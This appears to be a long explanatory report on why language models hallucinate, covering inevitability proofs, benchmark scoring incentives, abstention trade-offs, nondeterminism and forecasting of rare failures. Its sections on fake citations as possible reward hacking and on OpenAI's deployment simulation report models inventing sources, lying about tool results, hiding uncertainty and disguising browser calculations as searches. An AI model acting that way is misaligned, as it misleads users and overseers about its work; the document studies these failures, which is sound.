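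Hu and colleagues attribute this to competing associations. Text about special relativity nearly always mentions Einstein, so a model told that a physicist did *not* formulate the theory may answer "Einstein" anyway. In a second test, of 500 everyday choices, models sometimes advised walking to a mechanic and leaving behind the vehicle that needed inspection. Error rates on this test ranged from 3.6 to 36.4 per cent.

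The results are good evidence that missing knowledge isn't the only cause of falsehoods, but weaker evidence for this explanation. The researchers couldn't measure how often the associations appeared in the training text. A simple version of their idea, that models favour the more famous scientist, failed because the models made fewer errors in all eight settings when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The researchers now suspect narrower links, such as between a person and a prize. Gemini helped write the scientist questions, so its low error rates on them are hard to compare with the other models' rates. Because every question forced a choice between two answers, the tests don't show why a model invents an answer when it could decline.

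### Whether every model must hallucinate

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion with a different argument. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program could in principle work out. They count a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one question wrong however long it is trained. Their argument uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

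The method starts from a list of all the models under consideration and a list of all possible questions. It then builds a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer to question 1, from the second model's answer to question 2, and so on down the diagonal:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
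| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If each correct answer is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models reached so far on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The list can include every language model that exists, at every stage of its training. Xu and colleagues infer that nobody can eliminate hallucination, even by having a model check its own work.

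The theorem is sound, but its proof defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' answers. It does not show that the truth about birthdays or case law must also differ from what models say. Xu and colleagues do name some real tasks that no current model can do, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings. No training could enable a chatbot to complete that list, but it could easily reply that the list is too long.

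*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely give users a wrong answer, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong, users would get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

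Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, a developer can make the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as it likes. They conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice come from the data or the method, not from the limit shown by the diagonal argument. The amount of data needed may be enormous, though. Their proof assumes nothing about patterns in the truth, so the data might have to cover almost every question that users are likely to ask. The singleton bound describes the more usual situation, in which the developer doesn't have enough data.

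Kalai and colleagues answer Xu and colleagues with the counterexample of a system built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It would answer stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations, such as 3 + 8. It would say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. In their view, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and strictly only for well-calibrated ones. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure gives "I don't know" far more probability than the training text does, so its δ is large and the bound no longer applies.

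Xu and colleagues had already conceded that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't cover systems with outside sources such as a search engine. They claim only that a model that answers some questions beyond its training data will be wrong in some possible world. Kalai's database avoids such errors by answering only a narrow set of questions. Kalai and colleagues cite other proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones.

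The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how much a useful system has to answer. Abstaining sometimes loses very few correct answers. If a model knows 800 out of 1,000 birthdays, declining to guess the other 200 avoids about 199 false dates and loses, on average, about half a correct one. But if its guesses on 200 harder questions are right 60 per cent of the time, abstaining avoids 80 wrong answers and loses 120 right ones. Developers can't avoid this trade-off, but nothing forces them to release a model that presents a one-in-365 guess as fact.

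### Why guessing scores better

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess so often because of the industry's tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

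The researchers looked at ten influential tests, including SWE-bench, which uses real programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chatbots' replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply containing hallucinations, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an admission of not knowing.

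The classic remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident can set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), which rearranges to *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) These are the expected scores for answering at three levels of confidence:

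| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model should abstain whenever the score is negative. A tester can create the same incentive by giving *t* points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues add that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some exams for people do. A wrong answer about a lift's load limit is much more serious than an invented acronym, and a model needs to be given the penalty to set how confident it must be before answering. In their tests, models nearly always abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose. The researchers also want the established tests to change, because a separate hallucination test does little good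 if developers keep choosing models by scores that reward guessing. They acknowledge the drawback that ordinary users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole incentive argument. It says that a model doesn't choose between answering and abstaining, since it "simply computes the next token", and that incentives can change only the style of what it generates. This is a fair warning against taking the comparison with exam candidates literally. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable after a given question, which is all the incentive argument requires.

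Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises a test score, but they do not prove that test scores made today's models guess. The second claim is plausible, because developers compare versions of their models on such tests, but proving it would take an experiment that changed the scoring during training and measured the effect on hallucinations. If it is true, developers share the blame with the people who design the tests, and no developer can easily fix the problem alone without lowering some of its headline scores.

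### Fake citations before and after post-training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to testing what post-training does. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. A reply with a list of sources looks well supported, and a rater who doesn't check them can't tell invented ones from real ones. If raters reward replies that list sources, post-training could teach a model to invent them.

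Naboulsi published the predictions and most of the planned analysis before asking the models any questions. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but obscure ones, and a third about things for which no source exists. The study tested twelve checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at successive stages of training, from three families of open-weight models. Each family included a base model, a version trained on example answers, one trained further on people's or graders' preferences, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered each question under four different prompts, giving 43,200 answers.

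Fabrication rose steeply with post-training. On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation went from 4.8 per cent for base models to 56.7 per cent for the final releases. Asking for sources made the difference wider still. These are the estimates for all the questions:

| | Plain question | At least two citations requested | Change in percentage points |
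|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations about 28 points less often with that prompt than when asked for citations, so length doesn't explain most of the effect.

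The base models' low figures don't show that they were careful. One of them gave citations in only 5 per cent of its answers, compared with 76 per cent for the final release in the same family. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, that cited freely. Fabrications appeared in 48 per cent of its answers to the plain question and 72 per cent when the prompt asked for citations. With all fifteen checkpoints, the difference between base and post-trained models shrank to 41.5 points.

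The main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi had expected post-training to increase fabrication most for obscure works, because a source exists but the model probably hasn't learned it. In the twelve-checkpoint experiment, the increase was only slightly steeper for obscure works than for well-known ones, and random variation could easily account for the difference. That experiment had just a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance rose to 83 per cent, and the increase was slightly less steep for obscure works.

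Naboulsi therefore calls reward hacking possible but unproven. A test with a simple scoring program also supports it. The program used features such as the number and format of citations, but not whether the cited works existed, and it scored the final release higher than the base model in 86 per cent of pairs. This advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A careless rater who liked to see plenty of sources would therefore have rewarded the models that fabricated most, though nobody showed that the real raters behaved this way.

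The same results could arise because post-training teaches models to do what users ask. A model that tries to supply two citations when it knows none will invent them, even if training never rewarded fake ones. Most of the rise had also already appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate example answers and nobody scores their replies. Rewards therefore can't have caused most of it, unless people picked those examples because they looked well sourced.

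The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model with web access judged most of the citations. When checked against one person's labels, it had caught 78 per cent of the fakes, but about a fifth of the citations it called fake were real. It also became stricter partway through the work. The models tested had between 8 and 72 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have, and they answered without searching the web. The rates therefore don't apply to current chatbots.

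Under either explanation, developers contributed to the result. A developer that trains a model to supply sources on request can also train it to say when it has none. In this study, when the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68 to 32 per cent. To test whether rewards cause the fabrication, a researcher would have to train copies of the same base model differently, for example by rewarding one for every citation and another only for citations that exist.

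## How often current models make things up, and what reduces it

Naboulsi didn't test the leading commercial models. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes up-to-date figures for them from AA-Omniscience, a test that asks hard factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The test yields three scores, which can rank the same models in three different orders, so a claim that some model "hallucinates least" means little unless you know which score it is based on.

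### How the test works

The original version of the AA-Omniscience benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. The model being tested has no web access or reference documents, and is told that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

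A second model then sorts each reply into one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

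accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answers wrongly, out of those it fails to answer correctly. The net score takes off a point for each wrong answer, so accuracy minus the net score gives the error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly.

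These are some of the results from the launch in November 2025, with the middle two columns worked out from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |

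Grok 4 and GPT-5 tie for the highest accuracy, Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate, and Opus has the best net score. Haiku's hallucination rate is low because it answered far less often than GPT-5. When it did answer, it was wrong about 58 per cent of the time, much the same as GPT-5.

### The latest results

When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later the picture is very different. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. Its error rate is therefore about 79 − 67 = 12 per cent. It failed to give a right answer to 21 per cent of the questions, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57 per cent. (Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could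 be anywhere from 51 to 63 per cent.)

That is a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had at launch, even though this model gives far fewer wrong answers. As a model learns more, there are fewer questions it can't answer, so its total errors can fall even if it still guesses at most of those questions.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, but its accuracy must be well below Fable's. Fable has the three best net scores, 67, 65 and 64, at different effort settings. With its 4 per cent hallucination rate, Gemini would have beaten 64 if it had answered more than about 66 per cent of the questions correctly.

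| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at most 66 | fewer than 5 | at least 32 |

Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable wins on the net score, in which each wrong answer cancels one right answer. That penalty may be about right for a pub quiz, but it is much too low for questions about drug doses. With a three-point penalty, Fable's score would drop to 79 − 36 = 43, and Carbon would need an accuracy of only 49 per cent to beat it. With a nine-point penalty, Fable would score −29 and Carbon would need only about 5 per cent.

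The scores from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain why the best net score rose from 4.8 to 67. Google's results also changed sharply. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that its earlier Gemini 3 Pro had 54 per cent accuracy, an 88 per cent hallucination rate and a net score of 13. It therefore answered about 41 per cent of the questions wrongly and hardly ever declined to answer.

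A low hallucination rate on its own proves little. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes just behind Google's with 8 per cent, and another, MiniCPM5-1B, topped an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking with 1 per cent. Models that small can't store many facts, so they probably achieve these rates by declining to answer nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored zero at launch, enough for fourth place out of 36.

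Artificial Analysis now includes both abilities in its general ranking of AI models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10 per cent of the overall score and avoiding hallucinations another 5 per cent. Kalai and colleagues asked for the scores that developers compete on to give credit for abstaining, and this is a small step in that direction.

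### Why everyday rates differ

These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT gives false answers in everyday use. In some ways the test is harsher than ordinary use. Its makers picked questions that were difficult for leading models, the models can't search the web, and the grading is strict enough that "1.5" counts as wrong when the full version number is 1.5.0.

In other ways, the test is easier than ordinary use. Ordinary users seldom tell a chatbot that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one, and they ask for longer replies. If each factual claim has a 1 per cent chance of being false, and the errors are independent, a reply with 30 claims has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one false claim. The test questions are also all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources, so the results may not apply to someone asking in Swahili about Kenyan law.

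A developer can get a better figure by sampling real conversations that had search switched on and checking the claims in them. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't have the conversations.

### Search

With search, the model can read a fact instead of recalling it, using passages that the software fetches from the web or a company's document store. This can work extremely well with the right passages, as Hu and colleagues found when they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

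Models also stick fairly closely to documents they are given. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that this older Google model came second in October 2025 on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which checks summaries against their source text. But a faithful summary can still mislead if the source is wrong, out of date or about a different person with the same name.

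Most of the remaining errors arise before the model starts reading, because it needs some knowledge to write a sensible search query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

The model also has to search at the right time. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that search makes it more important for a model to recognise its own uncertainty. Otherwise, it may look up things it already has right, skip a search it needs, or accept a poor web page over its own correct answer. They add that a low error rate with search may reflect a good search engine, in which case errors will return when the search fails. Some questions also have no findable answer, such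 as a private person's unlisted birthday, so, as Kalai and colleagues note, accuracy can't reach 100 per cent however good the tools get.

### Reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps before answering helps when the model can work out the answer, as when DeepSeek-R1 counts letters. It should help much less when the answer is a date the model never learned.

Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucinations and made models less likely to abstain. They attribute this to training that rewards a model for finishing its line of reasoning with an answer, so the extra steps can end up justifying a guess. In the newest results, extra reasoning seems to do less harm. As Fable's effort setting was raised through its three highest levels, its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 77 to 78 to 79 per cent, while its error rate stayed at 12 or 13 per cent. All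 three settings involve a lot of reasoning, however, so the comparison can't show what would happen with none.

### Asking twice

A developer can also have the model answer the same question twice and compare the results. If the model picks a birthday at random, two attempts will agree only once in 365 times, so disagreement is a good sign that it was guessing. The check works badly on mistakes the model makes consistently. If a strong association produces the same wrong name nine times out of ten, both attempts will give that name 81 per cent of the time, and the error will go undetected.

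Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on four leading models, using the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise it replied "I don't know". The table shows the results without and with the check, with the last two columns worked out from the published scores:

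| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer that judged its product by accuracy alone would therefore reject the check, even though it reduced Grok 4's wrong answers by 32 points and its right answers by 13.

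### Telling the model what an error costs

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. In one version, they told the model that wrong answers carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess. Declining to answer gains nothing under that rule, so they replaced the agreement check with one where the model picked the better of its two answers. Grok 4's accuracy now rose from 0.49 to 0.51. In another version, they stated a penalty equivalent to one point per wrong answer, and the original check raised Grok 4's score from 0.22 to 0.26. All four models improved at every penalty they tried.

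Kalai and colleagues conclude that tests with stated rules would encourage developers to adopt such checks. That seems right, although the result with no penalty partly follows from the design, because the replacement check never declines. For anyone running a chatbot, a more useful finding is that announcing the penalty in the prompt raised scores without any check or retraining. Under the one-point penalty, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. A deployer could add a similar sentence to its chatbot's standing instructions at almost no cost.

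The models didn't adjust enough, though. With stated penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Training a model to abstain

Instructions work only as well as the model's training allows. Developers can train a model to abstain by including example conversations in which the right reply is "I don't know", or by rewarding a wrong answer less than no answer.

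Kalai and colleagues found that two small OpenAI models had very different error rates on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6 per cent of the questions correctly, got 76.8 per cent wrong and left 2.6 per cent unanswered. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the other 63.2 per cent. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The models also differ in other ways, so training to abstain may not explain the whole gap.

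Comparing GPT-5-mini's results under two prompts is cleaner. When told to guess if unsure, it got 21.8 per cent of questions right and 76.7 per cent wrong. Under the ordinary prompt it declined to answer more often, which reduced right answers by about 6 percentage points and wrong answers by about 56.

This kind of training is hard to get right. Yona and colleagues point out that the examples are fixed while the model's knowledge keeps changing during training. The examples can therefore teach the model to say "I don't know" about facts it has learned, or to answer confidently when it doesn't know. Training a model to decline questions about obscure facts can also make it evasive about well-known ones, or less helpful with code and creative writing.

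### Why caution loses right answers

Yona and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is that models can't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. This can be true even of a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 60 per cent and gets 60 per cent right, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help identify which answers to withhold.

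Researchers simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time to show how many right answers are lost when a developer reduces errors by discarding low-confidence answers. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence 71 per cent of the time. This figure, the model's separation, is usually between roughly 70 and 85 per cent in published studies. To cut the error rate to 5 per cent, the developer would have to discard 52 per cent of the model's right answers, keeping 360 of the original 750 for every 1,000 questions. With a separation of 85 per cent, the developer would lose about 28 per cent of them and keep 540. The loss falls below 5 per cent only when the separation reaches 95 per cent, and the researchers found no method that achieves this on this kind of question.

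This is a simulation, and some of the studies behind the range used GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. The paper also predates Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a 4 per cent hallucination rate. Google may have found a better way to separate right answers from wrong ones, or Carbon may decline to answer many questions it would get right. Researchers could find out which by telling Carbon to guess at every question and counting how many more it got right.

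Yona and colleagues would rather have models give doubtful answers with a phrase such as "I think, but I'm not sure" than withhold them. Readers would still get the correct answers and be warned about the wrong ones. The wording would have to match the model's uncertainty about each answer, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Hedging every answer equally would not help readers judge which ones to doubt. Current models usually sound confident even when they would answer differently the next time.

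A hedged answer is useful to a doctor who will check it. It is less useful to people who ignore such warnings, and Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from them. Hedging also does little to protect the person the answer is about. "She may have been convicted of arson" could still lead a landlord to reject an innocent applicant. And hedging doesn't help with errors the model makes consistently and confidently. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes", and only better knowledge can fix them.

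### What a developer can achieve now

On hard factual questions without search, a developer can now build a model that answers fewer than 5 in 100 wrongly but leaves about a third or more without a full answer. Another option is a model that answers about 12 in 100 wrongly and leaves only 9 without a full answer. Part of that difference may come from what the two models know, so the comparison may overstate or understate how many questions go without a full answer because of caution.

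Experiments that vary a single model's caution give a better idea of how many right answers caution loses. With the agreement check, Gemini 3 Pro lost one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, and GPT-5 lost one for every four. GPT-5-mini lost one for nearly every ten by declining to answer instead of guessing. Even at Gemini's rate, the worst of these, caution is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. An invented criminal conviction or drug dose easily meets that condition, but an invented answer to a film trivia question may not.

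The agreement check also makes each reply slower and more expensive because it requires two answers and a comparison between them. A developer can limit the check to questions about named people, medicine or law, and let the model guess more freely on other questions.

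## How far false outputs can be predicted or detected

A developer that checks only risky questions needs some idea of where its model will go wrong. The exact words of a reply are close to unpredictable, but developers can often predict the rate of a given kind of error to within a factor of two. Detectors that judge whether an answer the model has given is false work well in some settings and hardly at all in others.

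### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Models often give different replies to a repeated prompt even under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, which should produce the same reply every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 test in which the AI lab Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

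All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so replies can differ in wording without differing in accuracy. The replies continued to diverge after that point.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. If a computer kept three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still leave 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that such differences are usually far too small to matter, but they can change which of two tokens scores higher when the scores are almost equal.

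Thinking Machines found that a model's reply to the same prompt can change with how many other people are using the service. The server processes users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on the number of users. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches because that is faster, and this can change the reply, even though nothing from anyone else's conversation leaks into it. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of sums in parallel and may finish them in a varying order, but Thinking Machines found that this wasn't the reason, since the same multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

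The company fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds with the fix instead of 26, though the engineers had not tried hard to speed it up. The fix doesn't cover every cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips can also change answers, especially in models that write out long reasoning. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still warned that people wrongly assume outputs are repeatable at temperature 0.

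If a model's replies were repeatable, a developer that had kept the prompt, the settings and the model version could reproduce a false accusation and investigate it. But someone would still have to run the prompt once to find out what the reply is.

### Small changes of wording

Testing one prompt in advance also may not show how a model will respond to similar prompts. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same genetic data and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. For some models, the two lists barely overlapped, even though repeating either prompt gave very stable results. A developer that had tested only one of the prompts could have wrongly concluded from those stable results that the model was reliable.

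*AfriSyCo* (2026), a test of how models respond to assertions about African-language material, found that rewording a test could sharply change a model's answers. With one wording of a test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, the small model Qwen3-8B picked the answer the researchers were tracking in 34 of 48 cases (70.8 per cent). With a paraphrase, it did so in 2 of 48 (4.2 per cent). The sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

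Some systems are less sensitive to wording. *KairosAgent* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, reports that accuracy changed by less than two percentage points when the system's instructions for using tools were reworded. By contrast, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The size of the effect depends on the model and the task, so a developer has to measure it.

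A developer therefore has a good excuse for not knowing the exact words of a reply to a question it never tried, unless someone finds a way to work out a reply's content without running the model. It has a much weaker excuse for testing only one phrasing of an obvious question, such as whether a named person has a criminal record.

### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

A developer can estimate how often common errors occur by checking a random sample of replies, but rare errors are harder to catch. Suppose every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular harmful reply. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but there is a 63 per cent chance that it will appear at least once in a million real queries.

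To learn more from a small test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each query would produce the bad reply, rather than recording only whether it did. They either sampled many replies or calculated the probability of one specific reply from the model's token probabilities. A query that looks harmless may have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the bad reply. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

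The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. In the invented example below, a developer has measured the first two rows, which give a factor of 0.75, and forecasts the others.

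| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest query | Probability of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested their forecasting method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but still narrow enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure developers. The method's forecasts of the riskiest query were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that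 fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. People trying to get round a model's safeguards break that assumption by changing their approach as they go. Jones and colleagues also didn't forecast false statements. In principle, a developer could use the same method to forecast false accusations against named people, if it had a reliable way to recognise them.

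### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with what the models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers later ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They used about 1.3 million conversations in all, from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data.

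These are four of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

"Fabricated facts" covers only replies that present something as true although the model's written reasoning indicated that it wasn't, so it leaves out most ordinary hallucinations. "Lying about tools" means misstating or inventing the results of a search or other tool. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as if it came from a search.

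OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of its forecasts as a factor of 1.5. Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It very accurately forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, but for fabricated facts, assuming no change was more accurate. The simulation did better on large changes. Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, over three releases, it got the direction right in 12 cases out of 13, while OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts got 7 right.

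(The final forecasts for GPT-5.4 weren't strictly made before release. The team improved its method afterwards and froze the new forecasts before looking at the results.)

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, such as in how tools behaved. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the service perfectly.

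Very rare failures still go undetected. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Jones and colleagues' approach could help with such failures because it can estimate a risk from queries that have not yet produced a bad reply.

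A developer who had read the forecast of 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, or had assumed the old rate, would have expected fabrications to continue. The true rate was higher, at about 320 per 100,000, but this type of error was still foreseeable, which is what matters to those who base responsibility on foreseeability. The evidence on calculator hacking is more favourable to the developer, because a company relying on the forecast for it could honestly have believed that the problem had almost gone.

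The opposite conclusion would need evidence that important new kinds of error regularly appear only after release. Williams and colleagues found only one new kind of misbehaviour in the releases they studied, calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1. They showed afterwards that an automated search of simulated conversations would have caught it. That result is encouraging, but it is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour.

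OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that deployers and outside researchers generally can't get the private conversations that make these forecasts possible. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider could still have made a rough forecast from this public data.

### Whether the answer on the screen is false

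A rate doesn't tell a user whether to believe a particular answer. One approach is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary, which is the idea behind the agreement check. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a graded measure. Their method samples ten answers and uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, if *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

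semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

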